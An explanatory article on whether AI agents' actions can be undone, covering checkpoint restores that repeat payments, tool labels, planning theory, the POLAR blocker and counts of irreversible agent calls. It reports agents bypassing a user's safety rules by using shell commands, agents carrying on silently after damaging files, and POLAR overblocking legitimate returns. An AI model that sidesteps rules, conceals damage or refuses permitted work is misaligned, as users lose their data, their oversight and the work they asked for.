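An ordinary program would also pay twice if it generated a new random number after a crash, so language models are only part of the problem. But a programmer can decide in advance to make that program save the number before sending the payment. An agent decides what to send as it goes, and its framework, the software that runs it, may not time its checkpoints around payments.

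Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore duplicated the payment, and none of the 10 runs without one did. This shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the test used only one model and few runs. Even if a restore duplicated the payment only 74 percent of the time, all 10 runs would produce duplicates about one time in twenty. The test also didn't measure how often agents crash just after a payment.

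### Twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. None enforced exactly-once execution, which guarantees that each tool call takes effect once, even if the agent crashes and resumes.

They found at least 45 reports of related problems. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a workflow resumed. A maintainer confirmed the problem and said LangGraph's architecture makes it difficult to fix. CrewAI users reported that a group of agents ran twice and sent emails again. In n8n, a tool for automating workflows across programs, retries led to repeated charges. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding an agent doesn't undo what it did to outside systems.

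These reports show that the problem is widespread, but not how often it happens. Some of the reported cases had causes other than a restore. In Claude Code, for example, tools ran twice after the user gave permission for them.

### Effects that nobody is tracking

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader category, unrecorded external effects. These occur when an agent acts after a checkpoint and a restore then removes its record of the effect, which persists in the outside world. The result can be a duplicate payment or an orphaned effect, which still exists but which the agent can no longer confirm or cancel.

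Suppose an agent is replacing a credential, the secret that gives a program access to a cloud service. The service creates a new credential, but the agent crashes before saving its identifier. After the restore, the agent requests another and records only that one. The first credential still works, but the agent has no record of it and so no reason to revoke it. An unused credential could go unnoticed for much longer than a duplicate payment, which someone may notice on a bank statement.

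Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run. They found unrecorded external effects in 40 of the 1,735 runs, or 2.3 percent. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few could have had such effects. The rate would probably be higher for agents that make payments or send emails. The 2.3 percent also includes cases where the agent had lost its record but hadn't yet repeated anything.

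A natural remedy is to change when the agent saves its progress. Wu and colleagues tested saving before the action and saving after it in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources such as cloud servers. They caused a failure between the action and the save, then resumed each workflow from its latest checkpoint.

| Order | Problem after a crash in between | Failures in 96 workflows |
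|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | The agent repeats an action it has already taken | 90 |
| Save, then act | The agent skips an action it never took | 93 |

The failure rates are so high because the researchers made every crash happen at the worst moment, between the action and the save. In ordinary use, that gap may be very short, but it grows if the agent does something else before saving, such as checking the receipt in Bob's case.

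The better order depends on the action. A supplier who hasn't been paid will usually ask for the money, but one who has been paid twice may say nothing. It is usually better to send an urgent warning twice than not at all.

### Is it safer to start again?

The payment example also counts against Yang and colleagues' premise that DART can always safely fall back on rerunning the whole task. In a full rerun, the agent also starts with no record of having paid.

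A full rerun can do more damage than restoring a recent checkpoint. Suppose an agent must pay 12 suppliers $500 each, saves its progress after each payment, and crashes between the eighth payment and the next save. Restoring the last checkpoint repeats one payment, costing an extra $500. If the agent writes new reference numbers, rerunning the whole task repeats all eight payments, costing an extra $4,000.

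DART sometimes blocks a rollback because it would cross an irreversible effect, but a full rerun then restarts from before that same effect. In the scheduling test, for example, the assistant had already submitted the schedule when it failed, and the full rerun still counted as a success. The safety audit for scheduling checked the final result and the unaffected earlier work, but not lasting effects outside the agent, so it might have missed a second submission.

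Yang and colleagues exclude unrestricted rollback across irreversible side effects from their scope. Their premise is reasonable within narrower limits. A full rerun may waste only time if the task only reads information, or if every outside request keeps its original reference number and the service checks it.

### Old information in a changed world

A restored agent can also do damage by acting on information that was correct at the checkpoint but is now outdated. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent sends confidential documents to a company's current employees and saves the list of recipients in a checkpoint. An employee then leaves. If someone restores the checkpoint, the agent may send the next documents to the former employee.

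Wu and colleagues found that relevant outside conditions had changed since the checkpoint in 198 of their 1,735 runs, or about 11 percent. They also counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved states whose meaning depended on context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent saves "use the prices as of now" on Monday and someone restores that state on Thursday, the agent may use Thursday's prices.

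Restoring only part of an agent's work can create a similar mismatch. Cline, a programming agent, lets users restore their files without restoring the agent's task history. Suppose the agent fixes a security flaw, tests the program and notes that the tests passed. If the user then restores the files to their state before the fix, the flaw returns but the note remains in the task history. The agent may submit the flawed version without testing it again.

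In 489 runs (28 percent), a restore combined mismatched parts of the agent's state. All of these runs used Cline or Hermes, whose checkpoints mainly cover project files. Claude Code's file rewind could cause the same problem because it also leaves the conversation unchanged, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Old software can be dangerous in a changed setting too. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once activated an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. It had originally stopped once it had filled an order, but a later software change had broken this safeguard. When marked orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending trades to the market.

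While trying to fix this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that this made the problem worse. The rollback restored the earlier software, but incoming orders still used the marker in the new way, so they now activated the old function on those servers as well. The SEC order doesn't specify how much of Knight's loss of over $460 million came from the rollback.

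### When removing the cause isn't enough

Knight's staff removed code that wasn't causing the problem. Sometimes people remove the original cause and the system still stays broken. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for this. A follow-up, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes the trigger that starts such a failure from the effect that sustains it. An undo may remove the trigger but leave the sustaining effect in place.

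The best-known example is a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The program that sent a request resends it every four steps until it gets an answer.

A short surge in requests causes only a temporary delay, unless it makes the queue so long that every request waits more than four steps. Each request then arrives at least twice, so the normal 30 requests per step become at least 60, above the server's limit of 35. The queue keeps growing after the surge ends, and the server spends much of its time on requests it has already handled.

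Each program retries in order to recover from a delay, but together the retries prolong it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to interactions like this, in which measures meant to stabilise each part of a system destabilise another. Making the requests idempotent would stop a retry from changing the data twice, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because the server would still have to answer each retry.

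An agent could trigger a retry storm by changing a setting that slows a server down. If someone restores the setting ten minutes later, the server might still be overloaded. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, operators often have to take drastic measures such as restarting the system. In their retry example, the failure doesn't occur if programs wait progressively longer between retries, or if the server handles original requests before repeated ones.

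An undo could plausibly trigger such a failure too. For instance, if restoring a service made thousands of programs reconnect at once, the surge might cause one. None of these papers measures how often that happens.

### Git and the missing changes

An undo can also cause trouble much later, when someone tries to redo the work. Suppose developers make changes A and B on a separate Git branch and merge them into the main version. The merge breaks something, so they revert it, which removes A and B. They then add corrections C and D to the branch and merge it again. The main version receives C and D, but A and B are still missing.

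Reverting a merge in Git removes its changes but leaves the merge in the project's history (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008, *How to revert a faulty merge*). If the same branch is merged again, Git therefore treats the changes from the first merge as already shared and adds only what is new. According to Git's manual, reverting a merge declares that you will never want its changes.

In Git, the second merge leaves out work because the record of the first merge remains after its changes are gone. The payment example has the opposite fault, in which the agent repeats an action because the restore erased the record of it.

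The remedy depends on how the developers repaired the branch. If they added corrections on top of the old changes, they should first revert the revert, which brings A and B back, and then merge. If they rebuilt the branch from scratch, they can merge it directly, and reverting the revert would probably create many conflicts. An agent told only to merge the repaired branch therefore has to check for an earlier revert and find out how the developers repaired it.

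## Can anyone tell, at the moment of acting, whether an action can be undone?

If an agent's software could identify reversible actions in advance, it could let the agent take them freely and require a person's approval for any others. This requires classifying each action before it happens, usually from the information available at that point: the tool, its arguments, the current state and the conversation so far. A classification based only on this information is a local judgement.

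Some designers treat reversibility as a fixed property of each tool, so they think a label is enough to tell the agent whether an action can be undone. Planning researchers think it also depends on the state in which the agent acts. A more sceptical view is that it depends on facts the agent can't see, such as who is about to read the affected record.

### A label on each tool

The Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects many agents to their tools, lets a tool's author label it with four hints. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post gives the values that software should assume for any hints the author leaves out.

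| Hint | Question | Assumed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Does it do more than add things? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

None of these hints covers reversibility. A tool that moves files to the trash could count as destructive, even though the user can get the files back. The author of a tool that sends email could reasonably call it non-destructive because it only adds a message, but the sender can't take the email back once the recipient has read it.

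The default answers are cautious, but many tool authors leave the hints out, and agent software doesn't always apply the defaults strictly. A dishonest author can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the protocol, software must therefore treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted source.

Even an honest author may not know enough to label a tool correctly. Suppose the clinic's cancellation tool only changes one field in a database. Its author could call it closed-world because it contacts nobody. But the messaging service that texts the patients is a separate program, which the clinic may have installed years later. The Model Context Protocol post makes a similar point about data theft, that the danger of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has.

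*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) requires a fixed tag, reversible or irreversible, on everything an agent can do, such as writing a file or making a payment. Only irreversible actions need human approval, and only if nobody has already checked the instructions the agent is following. The aim is to ask for approval less often, because busy operators who get too many requests start approving all of them.

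Metere calls an effect reversible if the software can return "a single object" to its earlier state from a recent snapshot, "without external coordination". An effect is irreversible if the software can't, on its own, restore "the prior state of the affected world". The clinic's cancellation fits both definitions, because the software can restore the appointment record without anyone's help but can't restore the plans of a patient who has read the text.

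Metere's system partly avoids this problem by sending reversible actions through a buffer, which holds each change in memory until the software commits or discards it. The "reversible" tag is accurate as long as the buffer hides the change. Once the buffer releases a cancellation to the database, the messaging service can read it, but the action is still tagged "reversible".

Metere also tested a check that compares changes to a chosen set of files with the log of approved actions. In 27,000 simulated runs, it caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the log matched the files, but not that the tags were right, because the check didn't cover whether anyone had read the files.

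### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues use fixed labels to predict how well an agent can adapt when a user changes their mind partway through a task. They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. If seven of a task's ten tools qualify, ρ is 0.7, and anyone can calculate this before the agent starts.

Zhai and colleagues derive from this that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. For a 20-step run with a ratio of 0.7, that minimum is six. However, the ratio counts tools, not calls, so the result holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one email tool among ten might never use it, or might use it in half its steps.

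When a request changes, Zhai and colleagues' program, the Revision Absorber, finds the agent's earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns the agent's context to just before that action, compensates for what followed, and lets the agent plan again. They prove that returning to this point minimizes compensation and wasted work, provided that going back further always means at least as much of both.

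They tested the program on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, including 144 for each method in the table. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
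| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the Absorber but used about 15 percent fewer tokens. The small difference in quality between them could easily be chance. Discarding fewer steps matters most when the steps have side effects, such as bookings that the agent would have to cancel and make again.

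StreamBench can't show whether fixed labels are accurate, because the researchers simulated the tools and labelled them in advance. No messaging service or waiting-list program was reading the results. The Absorber looks for conflicts only among actions labelled compensable or irreversible, so it would skip the clinic's cancellations if they were wrongly labelled "reversible". Zhai and colleagues leave tests with live tools to future work.

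### When the answer depends on the state

Automated planning is the study of programs that find sequences of actions leading to a goal. In this field, a state is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as reversible if further actions can lead back to the original state.

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a follow-up paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, restates the definition for a chosen set of states. Here *a*[*s*] is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. The action is reversible in the set if, for every *s* in it where the action is possible, some sequence of actions π leads back to *s*, so that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*. The sequence may be different for each starting state. If one sequence works for all of them, the action is uniformly reversible.

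An undo button that always performs the same steps works only if the action is uniformly reversible, and many actions aren't. Suppose a tool sets an appointment's status to "cancelled", whatever it was before. An undo that sets it to "confirmed" is right if the appointment was confirmed, but wrong if it was provisional. Morak and colleagues use this kind of case in a proof. If an action and its undo take two different starting states to the same final state, they can have restored only one of them.

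They conclude that a fixed undo works from every state only if the action's preconditions determine the value of every fact that the action or the undo touches. A tool that cancels confirmed appointments but not provisional ones can have a fixed undo. Alternatively, the software can save the old status before changing it, as a checkpoint does.

It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible, even with a complete description of the world. Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that checking for a reasonably short way back has higher computational complexity than finding a reasonably short plan, because there must be a way back for every state in the set being considered, whereas a plan only has to work from one starting state.

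### The cost of getting back

An action may also have several possible outcomes. Med, Chrpa and colleagues define two kinds of reversibility for such actions in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has a way back that might succeed, and strongly reversible if every outcome has a way back that will eventually succeed.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) also considers the cost of undoing an action. In the paper's example, a shopping agent has an item in its cart and places an order. Undoing the order means getting the item back into the cart with no order outstanding. Every action costs 1 unit, except returning an item, which costs 10.

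An agent can undo an order that hasn't shipped by cancelling it, searching for the item again and adding it to the cart, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling it, and the total cost is 12. The item may also become unavailable just as the agent adds it to the cart, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so no budget is large enough to guarantee the undo. Adding an item to the cart, by contrast, never costs more than 1 to undo.

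Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when undoing the action is guaranteed to cost no more than a small amount, and considering human approval otherwise. This is more useful than a yes-or-no label, because an expensive return and a click on "remove" may both be labeled reversible.

They then tried to classify all 1,871 actions in a standard set of planning problems.

| Result | Actions |
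|---|---|
| Undo guaranteed within a fixed cost | 383 |
| Undo eventually succeeds, but with no limit on its cost | 506 |
| Undo possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Undecided | 813 |

The tests left 43 percent of the actions undecided. Some of these may still be reversible, because the tests covered only undos that work from every state, and their simplified search can miss one. But the planner in these small artificial worlds knew every relevant fact, and an agent in a real office knows much less.

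In planning theory, a planner would correctly classify the clinic's cancellation as irreversible if its description of the state included what each patient had read, because no available action makes a patient unread a text. If the description covered only the appointment table, the planner would classify the cancellation as easily reversible.

### POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that serve customers. The paper's program, also called POLAR, checks each call that would change something and blocks it if it can't find a good enough way to undo the change.

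A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed and gives each entry a confidence weight *w* of up to 1. The program combines these entries with the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's completed calls. It then looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one.

| How the tool's effect can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
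| It is reversible only under a certain condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up permanently | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the author is 90 percent confident in a compensation, a loss of 0.1 gives it a score of 0.81 and it passes, but a loss of 0.2 gives it a score of 0.72 and POLAR blocks the call.

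Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, attempting 150 runs for each combination. They measured task reward, a score for how well the agent completed the customer's task.

| Setting | Models that improved | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

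POLAR helped in 8 of the 18 combinations, mostly with weaker models in the airline setting. It did badly in retail, where it often blocked agents from returning or exchanging delivered items. Those actions score 0 because they have outside effects, but an irreversible action may be exactly what the customer wants.

The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. When the researchers kept only the entries for exact inverses, POLAR blocked nearly every change, because the airline setting has no such entries. Average reward for the model Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show a benefit beyond general caution and that task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

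POLAR clearly records why it blocked each call, which helps people find errors in the entries. But a missing entry can let a harmful action through. At the clinic, POLAR would block the cancellations if the author had listed the texts as an outside effect, but the author would have to know about the messaging service to list them.

### Two clinics that look the same

Suppose two clinics use the same agent and appointment software. At each clinic, the agent is about to cancel an appointment for the same time, with the same tool and arguments, after an identical conversation. Both cancellations are mistakes, and someone will restore each record in twenty minutes.

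At the first clinic, nobody reads the appointment table until the evening, so the undo will be complete. At the second, a messaging service reads the change within a minute and texts the patient, who books elsewhere. The agent cannot see whether a clinic has such a service.

A rule that uses only what the agent can see must give the same verdict at both clinics, because the agent sees the same information at each. A verdict of "reversible" is wrong at the second clinic, and "irreversible" is wrong at the first. A rule that chooses at random, returning "reversible" with probability *p*, is wrong with probability *p* at the second clinic and 1 − *p* at the first, so it is still wrong at least half the time at one of them.

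A rule that labels every action irreversible never lets a harmful one through as reversible, but it is useless for deciding when to ask a person, because the agent would have to ask every time. POLAR's results in retail show the possible drawbacks of too much blocking.

This argument still holds for a better model or a longer chain of reasoning, because the missing fact isn't in the information available to the agent. The argument resembles the proof by Morak and colleagues, in which a fixed undo can't distinguish between two starting states that now look the same. Saving the old value solves the problem in that proof, but here the agent could save every value it can see and still not know about the messaging service.

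Knowing everything about the present might not be enough either. Lanese, Phillips and Ulidowski (2023) study reversibility in systems where several programs run at once. In their theory, an action can be undone if and only if it is independent of all the actions that follow it. Suppose two clinics are identical at 09:00, including their messaging services. If the patient at one checks her phone at 09:05 and the patient at the other doesn't check hers until noon, only the first has time to book elsewhere before the correction arrives.

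Although the argument shows that no local rule is right in every case, such rules could still be right most of the time. For some actions, an agent can tell from the visible facts whether the action can be undone. Reading a file in a private folder changes nothing outside the agent, and deleting the only copy of a document is irreversible whoever else is watching. The difficult cases are ordinary changes to shared records, which look harmless and usually are. Designers have three main ways to handle these cases without classifying every action as irreversible.

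### Keeping readers out

One is isolation, in which the system guarantees that nobody can read a change before its release. Until then, the two clinics no longer differ, so the agent can safely treat the change as reversible, as with Metere's buffer or Gmail's 30-second delay.

This makes the question easier, because the agent doesn't need to know who the readers are, only that the system keeps all of them out. But the guarantee has to cover every route to the data. A buffer that hides a change from the database doesn't help if the agent has already described the change in a chat with a patient.

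However, isolation ends when the system releases the text, and from then on the two clinics differ again. The system can control when a patient receives the text, but not what she does after reading it.

### Listing the readers

Another option is to give the agent the missing facts. The second clinic could keep a register of every program that subscribes to changes in the appointment table. Before cancelling anything, the agent's software would check the register, find the messaging service and ask a person. At the first clinic, the register would be empty, so the agent could go ahead.

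The Model Context Protocol may eventually provide a way to deliver such facts. In *SEP-1862*, GitHub's Sam Morrow (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting an agent's software query a tool about a particular call before making it. The tool could then give a different answer for an appointment next month than for one in ten minutes. In April 2026 the proposal was still a draft, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed whether labels should be able to change between calls as an open question.

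The two-clinics argument no longer applies if the register is complete, because the agent can see the difference between the clinics. In practice, a register covers only readers who sign up or whom the system can detect. It would miss a receptionist who photographs the screen, a program that copies the whole table each night, and anything that reads from that copy. It can also go out of date between the agent's check and its action.

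Human readers are harder to list usefully. The clinic can record which patients would get a text, but not who will read it within twenty minutes or what they will decide. It could cautiously list everyone with access to the table as a possible reader, but at a clinic where fifty people have access, that would amount to the rule that treats everything as irreversible.

### Using the odds

The agent can also estimate the probability that an action can't be undone, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 1 percent of the agent's cancellations are mistakes, and asking a person, who always catches them, costs €0.50 of staff time. A mistake costs €200 if somebody acts on it before it is undone, and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the probability that somebody does, going ahead without asking costs an average of 0.01 × *q* × €200, or €2 × *q*, so the agent should ask if *q* is above 25 percent.

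If one clinic in ten has a fast messaging service whose texts patients always act on, and the other nine have no readers, *q* is 10 percent for an agent that can't tell them apart. Going ahead costs €0.20 per cancellation on average and asking costs €0.50, so going ahead is the best policy across all ten clinics. But all the harm falls on patients at the clinic with the messaging service, which pays €2 per cancellation while the others pay nothing.

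The calculation changes when one mistake would affect many actions. If a misread instruction would cancel 40 appointments, and a single question would cover all of them, going ahead costs €8 on average and asking still costs €0.50. An agent that judges each cancellation separately would compare €0.20 with €0.50 and go ahead all 40 times, so its software should count the actions that depend on the same instruction.

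An agent's own records are a poor source for these probabilities. At both clinics, the log records a cancellation followed by a successful restore. Unless someone reports the patient who went elsewhere, the agent could make the same mistake repeatedly and learn that its undo always works. Planning models like those Canonaco and colleagues use don't include probabilities, so they set limits on the cost instead of calculating an average. That protects better against rare disasters, but the limit covers only costs that appear in the model.

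For human readers, a clinic could estimate the odds by following up with patients after past mistakes. In the invented clinic example, 6 of the 40 patients (15 percent) booked elsewhere within twenty minutes. That rate would help the clinic decide how cautious to be, but not predict which patients would leave after the next mistake. It would also be of little use for a different kind of mistake, such as wrongly telling a patient that her test result was normal.

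### Asking someone who knows

AI developers also ask their models to use judgement. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how its model Claude should behave, tells Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions and says that the moment just before one is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, asks models to control their side effects, tell users about them and prefer approaches that are easy to reverse.

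This advice is sensible for actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a database. It helps less with a cancellation that looks harmless, because the model has to recognise the risk before it will pause, and nothing at the two clinics indicates the risk.

Asking a person also helps only if that person knows more than the agent. A longtime receptionist at the second clinic knows that patients get a text within a minute, even if nobody has written this down. An outside contractor who sees only "Cancel 40 appointments?" on a screen is making the same local judgement as the agent. It would be more useful for the agent to ask the receptionist about what it can't find out itself, such as "Does anyone get a message when I do this?"

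## How many agent actions are irreversible, and what do the counts miss?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers' programs use to access its models. About 0.8 percent of the calls, or 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers also estimated that 73 percent of calls had a person involved in some way, and they concluded that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible.

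Anthropic's model Claude classified each call using the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and it could answer "not inferable" if it couldn't tell. The researchers checked the results against internal data where they could, but privacy constraints kept them from inspecting customers' data by hand. They also had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call without seeing what came after it.

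The 0.8 percent figure therefore comes from almost a million local judgements, which can't take into account whether a clinic texts its patients. Claude would probably have classed the clinic's 40 cancellations as reversible changes to a status field.

### Which way the errors point

| Limit of the count | Likely effect on the 0.8 percent |
|---|---|
| A call doesn't show who will read the result later | Too low |
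| A call doesn't show what work a later rollback will erase | Too low |
| Some calls are tests with simulated effects | Probably too high |
| Claude may misjudge a call | Either way |
| Long coding tasks contribute many calls each | Probably lower than an average over tasks |

Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Simulated trades affect nobody, so counting them as irreversible inflates the number of irreversible actions. Simulated calls also add to the total number of calls, so they inflate the percentage only if they look irreversible more often than real calls do. That seems likely, because several of the highest-risk groups of calls appeared to be security tests.

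Small classification errors matter a lot when a category is this rare. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 flagged calls would be mistakes.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task, while a customer-service agent looks up an order and sends one email. Counting by call gives the coding task far more weight, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a typical task includes an irreversible action. It also covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the company expected riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common.

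### Two illustrations

Nobody has measured how many of the other 99.2 percent of calls had lasting effects. If, for example, 1 percent did, the total would be 0.8 + (0.01 × 99.2), or about 1.8 percent of all calls.

| Share of the other calls with lasting effects | Hidden irreversible calls | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 5.8% |

If 1 percent of the calls that Claude did not flag had hidden lasting effects, they would outnumber the 8,000 it did flag. However, many calls only read information, and these seldom leave anything to undo. If 60 percent of the unflagged calls only read information, about 2.5 percent of the remaining unflagged calls would need to have lasting effects to reach that 1 percent.

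The second illustration concerns whole tasks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session with a coding agent can run to hundreds of steps. If a task has 200 calls, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992^200, or about 80 percent. With the 1.8 percent from the first illustration, it would be about 97 percent.

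But the calls in a task aren't independent. An agent that emails customers may send messages all day, while one that edits draft documents may never send any. The table shows three patterns for tasks of 200 calls. In each, 0.8 percent of all calls are irreversible, an average of 1.6 per task.

| Pattern | Tasks with at least one irreversible call |
|---|---|
| Irreversible calls occur independently | 80% |
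| 8% of tasks have 20 each, and the others have none | 8% |
| Every task ends with one or two | 100% |

Anthropic's data can't show which of these patterns holds, because the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions. The difference matters when deciding where to require human approval, because in the second pattern a few agents need nearly all the attention, while in the third every task needs some.

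### Counting tools instead of calls

Waghmare and Sufi get a much higher figure by counting tools. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 21.5 percent of the tools in the irreversible class and 62.1 percent in the lowest class, which includes read-only tools.

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. Suppose an agent has five tools, one of which sends email, and it sends one email in every 125 calls. Then 20 percent of its tools are irreversible, but only 0.8 percent of its calls are. The registry also generally classifies a tool by its broadest effect, even if agents mostly use it for something milder.

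The registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had classed as exactly reversible, but the review put only 2 tools in that class.

Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. The shift could mean that many apparently reversible tools have hidden effects, or that the AI reviewer was overcautious. Sufi also co-wrote the paper, so the review is weak evidence about which labels are right, but it shows that the count can change greatly with the reviewer's assumptions.

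### How often does anyone test the recovery?

A count of irreversible actions is reassuring only if people can reverse the others. Researchers seldom test this, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between sessions. Of the 435 works coded for the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27, or about 6 percent, offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what resources it took.

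Fewer than 27 of the works deal with effects on the outside world, because the count combines three kinds of rollback: restoring a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues judge the last kind the rarest. They also searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the share in the wider literature may be even lower. These figures count research works, so they don't mean that 94 percent of agents' actions are irreversible.

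None of the works reports whether recovery succeeded, so they can't show whether an agent could undo a tool's effects after its permission had lapsed. Suppose an agent shares a confidential document through a public link, and the owner then revokes the agent's access. The link still works, but the agent can no longer remove it. Ding and colleagues' list of what the field lacks includes rollback of tools' changes within the limits of an agent's authority.

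There is more evidence from everyday use, mostly from complaints. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public reports of people using recovery features in real work with 38 coding agents and other agent programs, and counted at most one report for each type of feature in each program.

| Recovery feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
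| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

Of the remaining 109 reports, 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failed one, and 10 are unclear. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost some of their own uncommitted work with it. Logs were comparatively effective, with no outright failures, because they helped people work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

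These counts aren't failure rates because, for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub's issue pages, where people mostly write when something breaks. AI agents also did the initial labeling, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

A more solid finding is that none of the 38 programs offered a way to compensate for what an agent had done in outside systems, though two could clean up their own changes when a later step failed. This fits with the survey of 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

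### What incident collections record

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and assessed the damage in the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The results below cover the cases where they could tell whether the user could recover.

| Recovery | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy, for example with Git | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
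| Partial permanent loss | 17% |
| Total permanent loss | 23% |

The 40 percent figure for permanent losses is a share of reported mishaps, so the rate among all actions could still be very low. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute.

Hidden damage is especially likely to be missing from the reports, because somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether and when the user noticed, 83 percent involved users who noticed immediately and 10 percent users who noticed later. In the rest, the user never noticed, and security researchers reported the problem. In 68 percent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, which gave users little help in finding the damage.

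Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructs a case in which a user noticed damage too late to undo it from a backup. The Claude Code user had written safety rules for part of a project, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. The agent used shell commands instead, and one of them put an invisible null byte, a character that doesn't belong in text, into a document. Days later, the user noticed that Git was treating the document as binary data. By then the damaged version was already in Git and the backups, so restoring the file from backup brought the null byte back too.

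This was one of 30 incidents that Yan chose because the public record was detailed enough to study. In 16 of them, the person noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. No one in any of the 30 reported noticing it before the action began. Even in this well-documented group, 11 reports didn't describe any recovery work. People may have repaired the damage without writing about it, or given up, so the missing descriptions don't show that recovery was easy.

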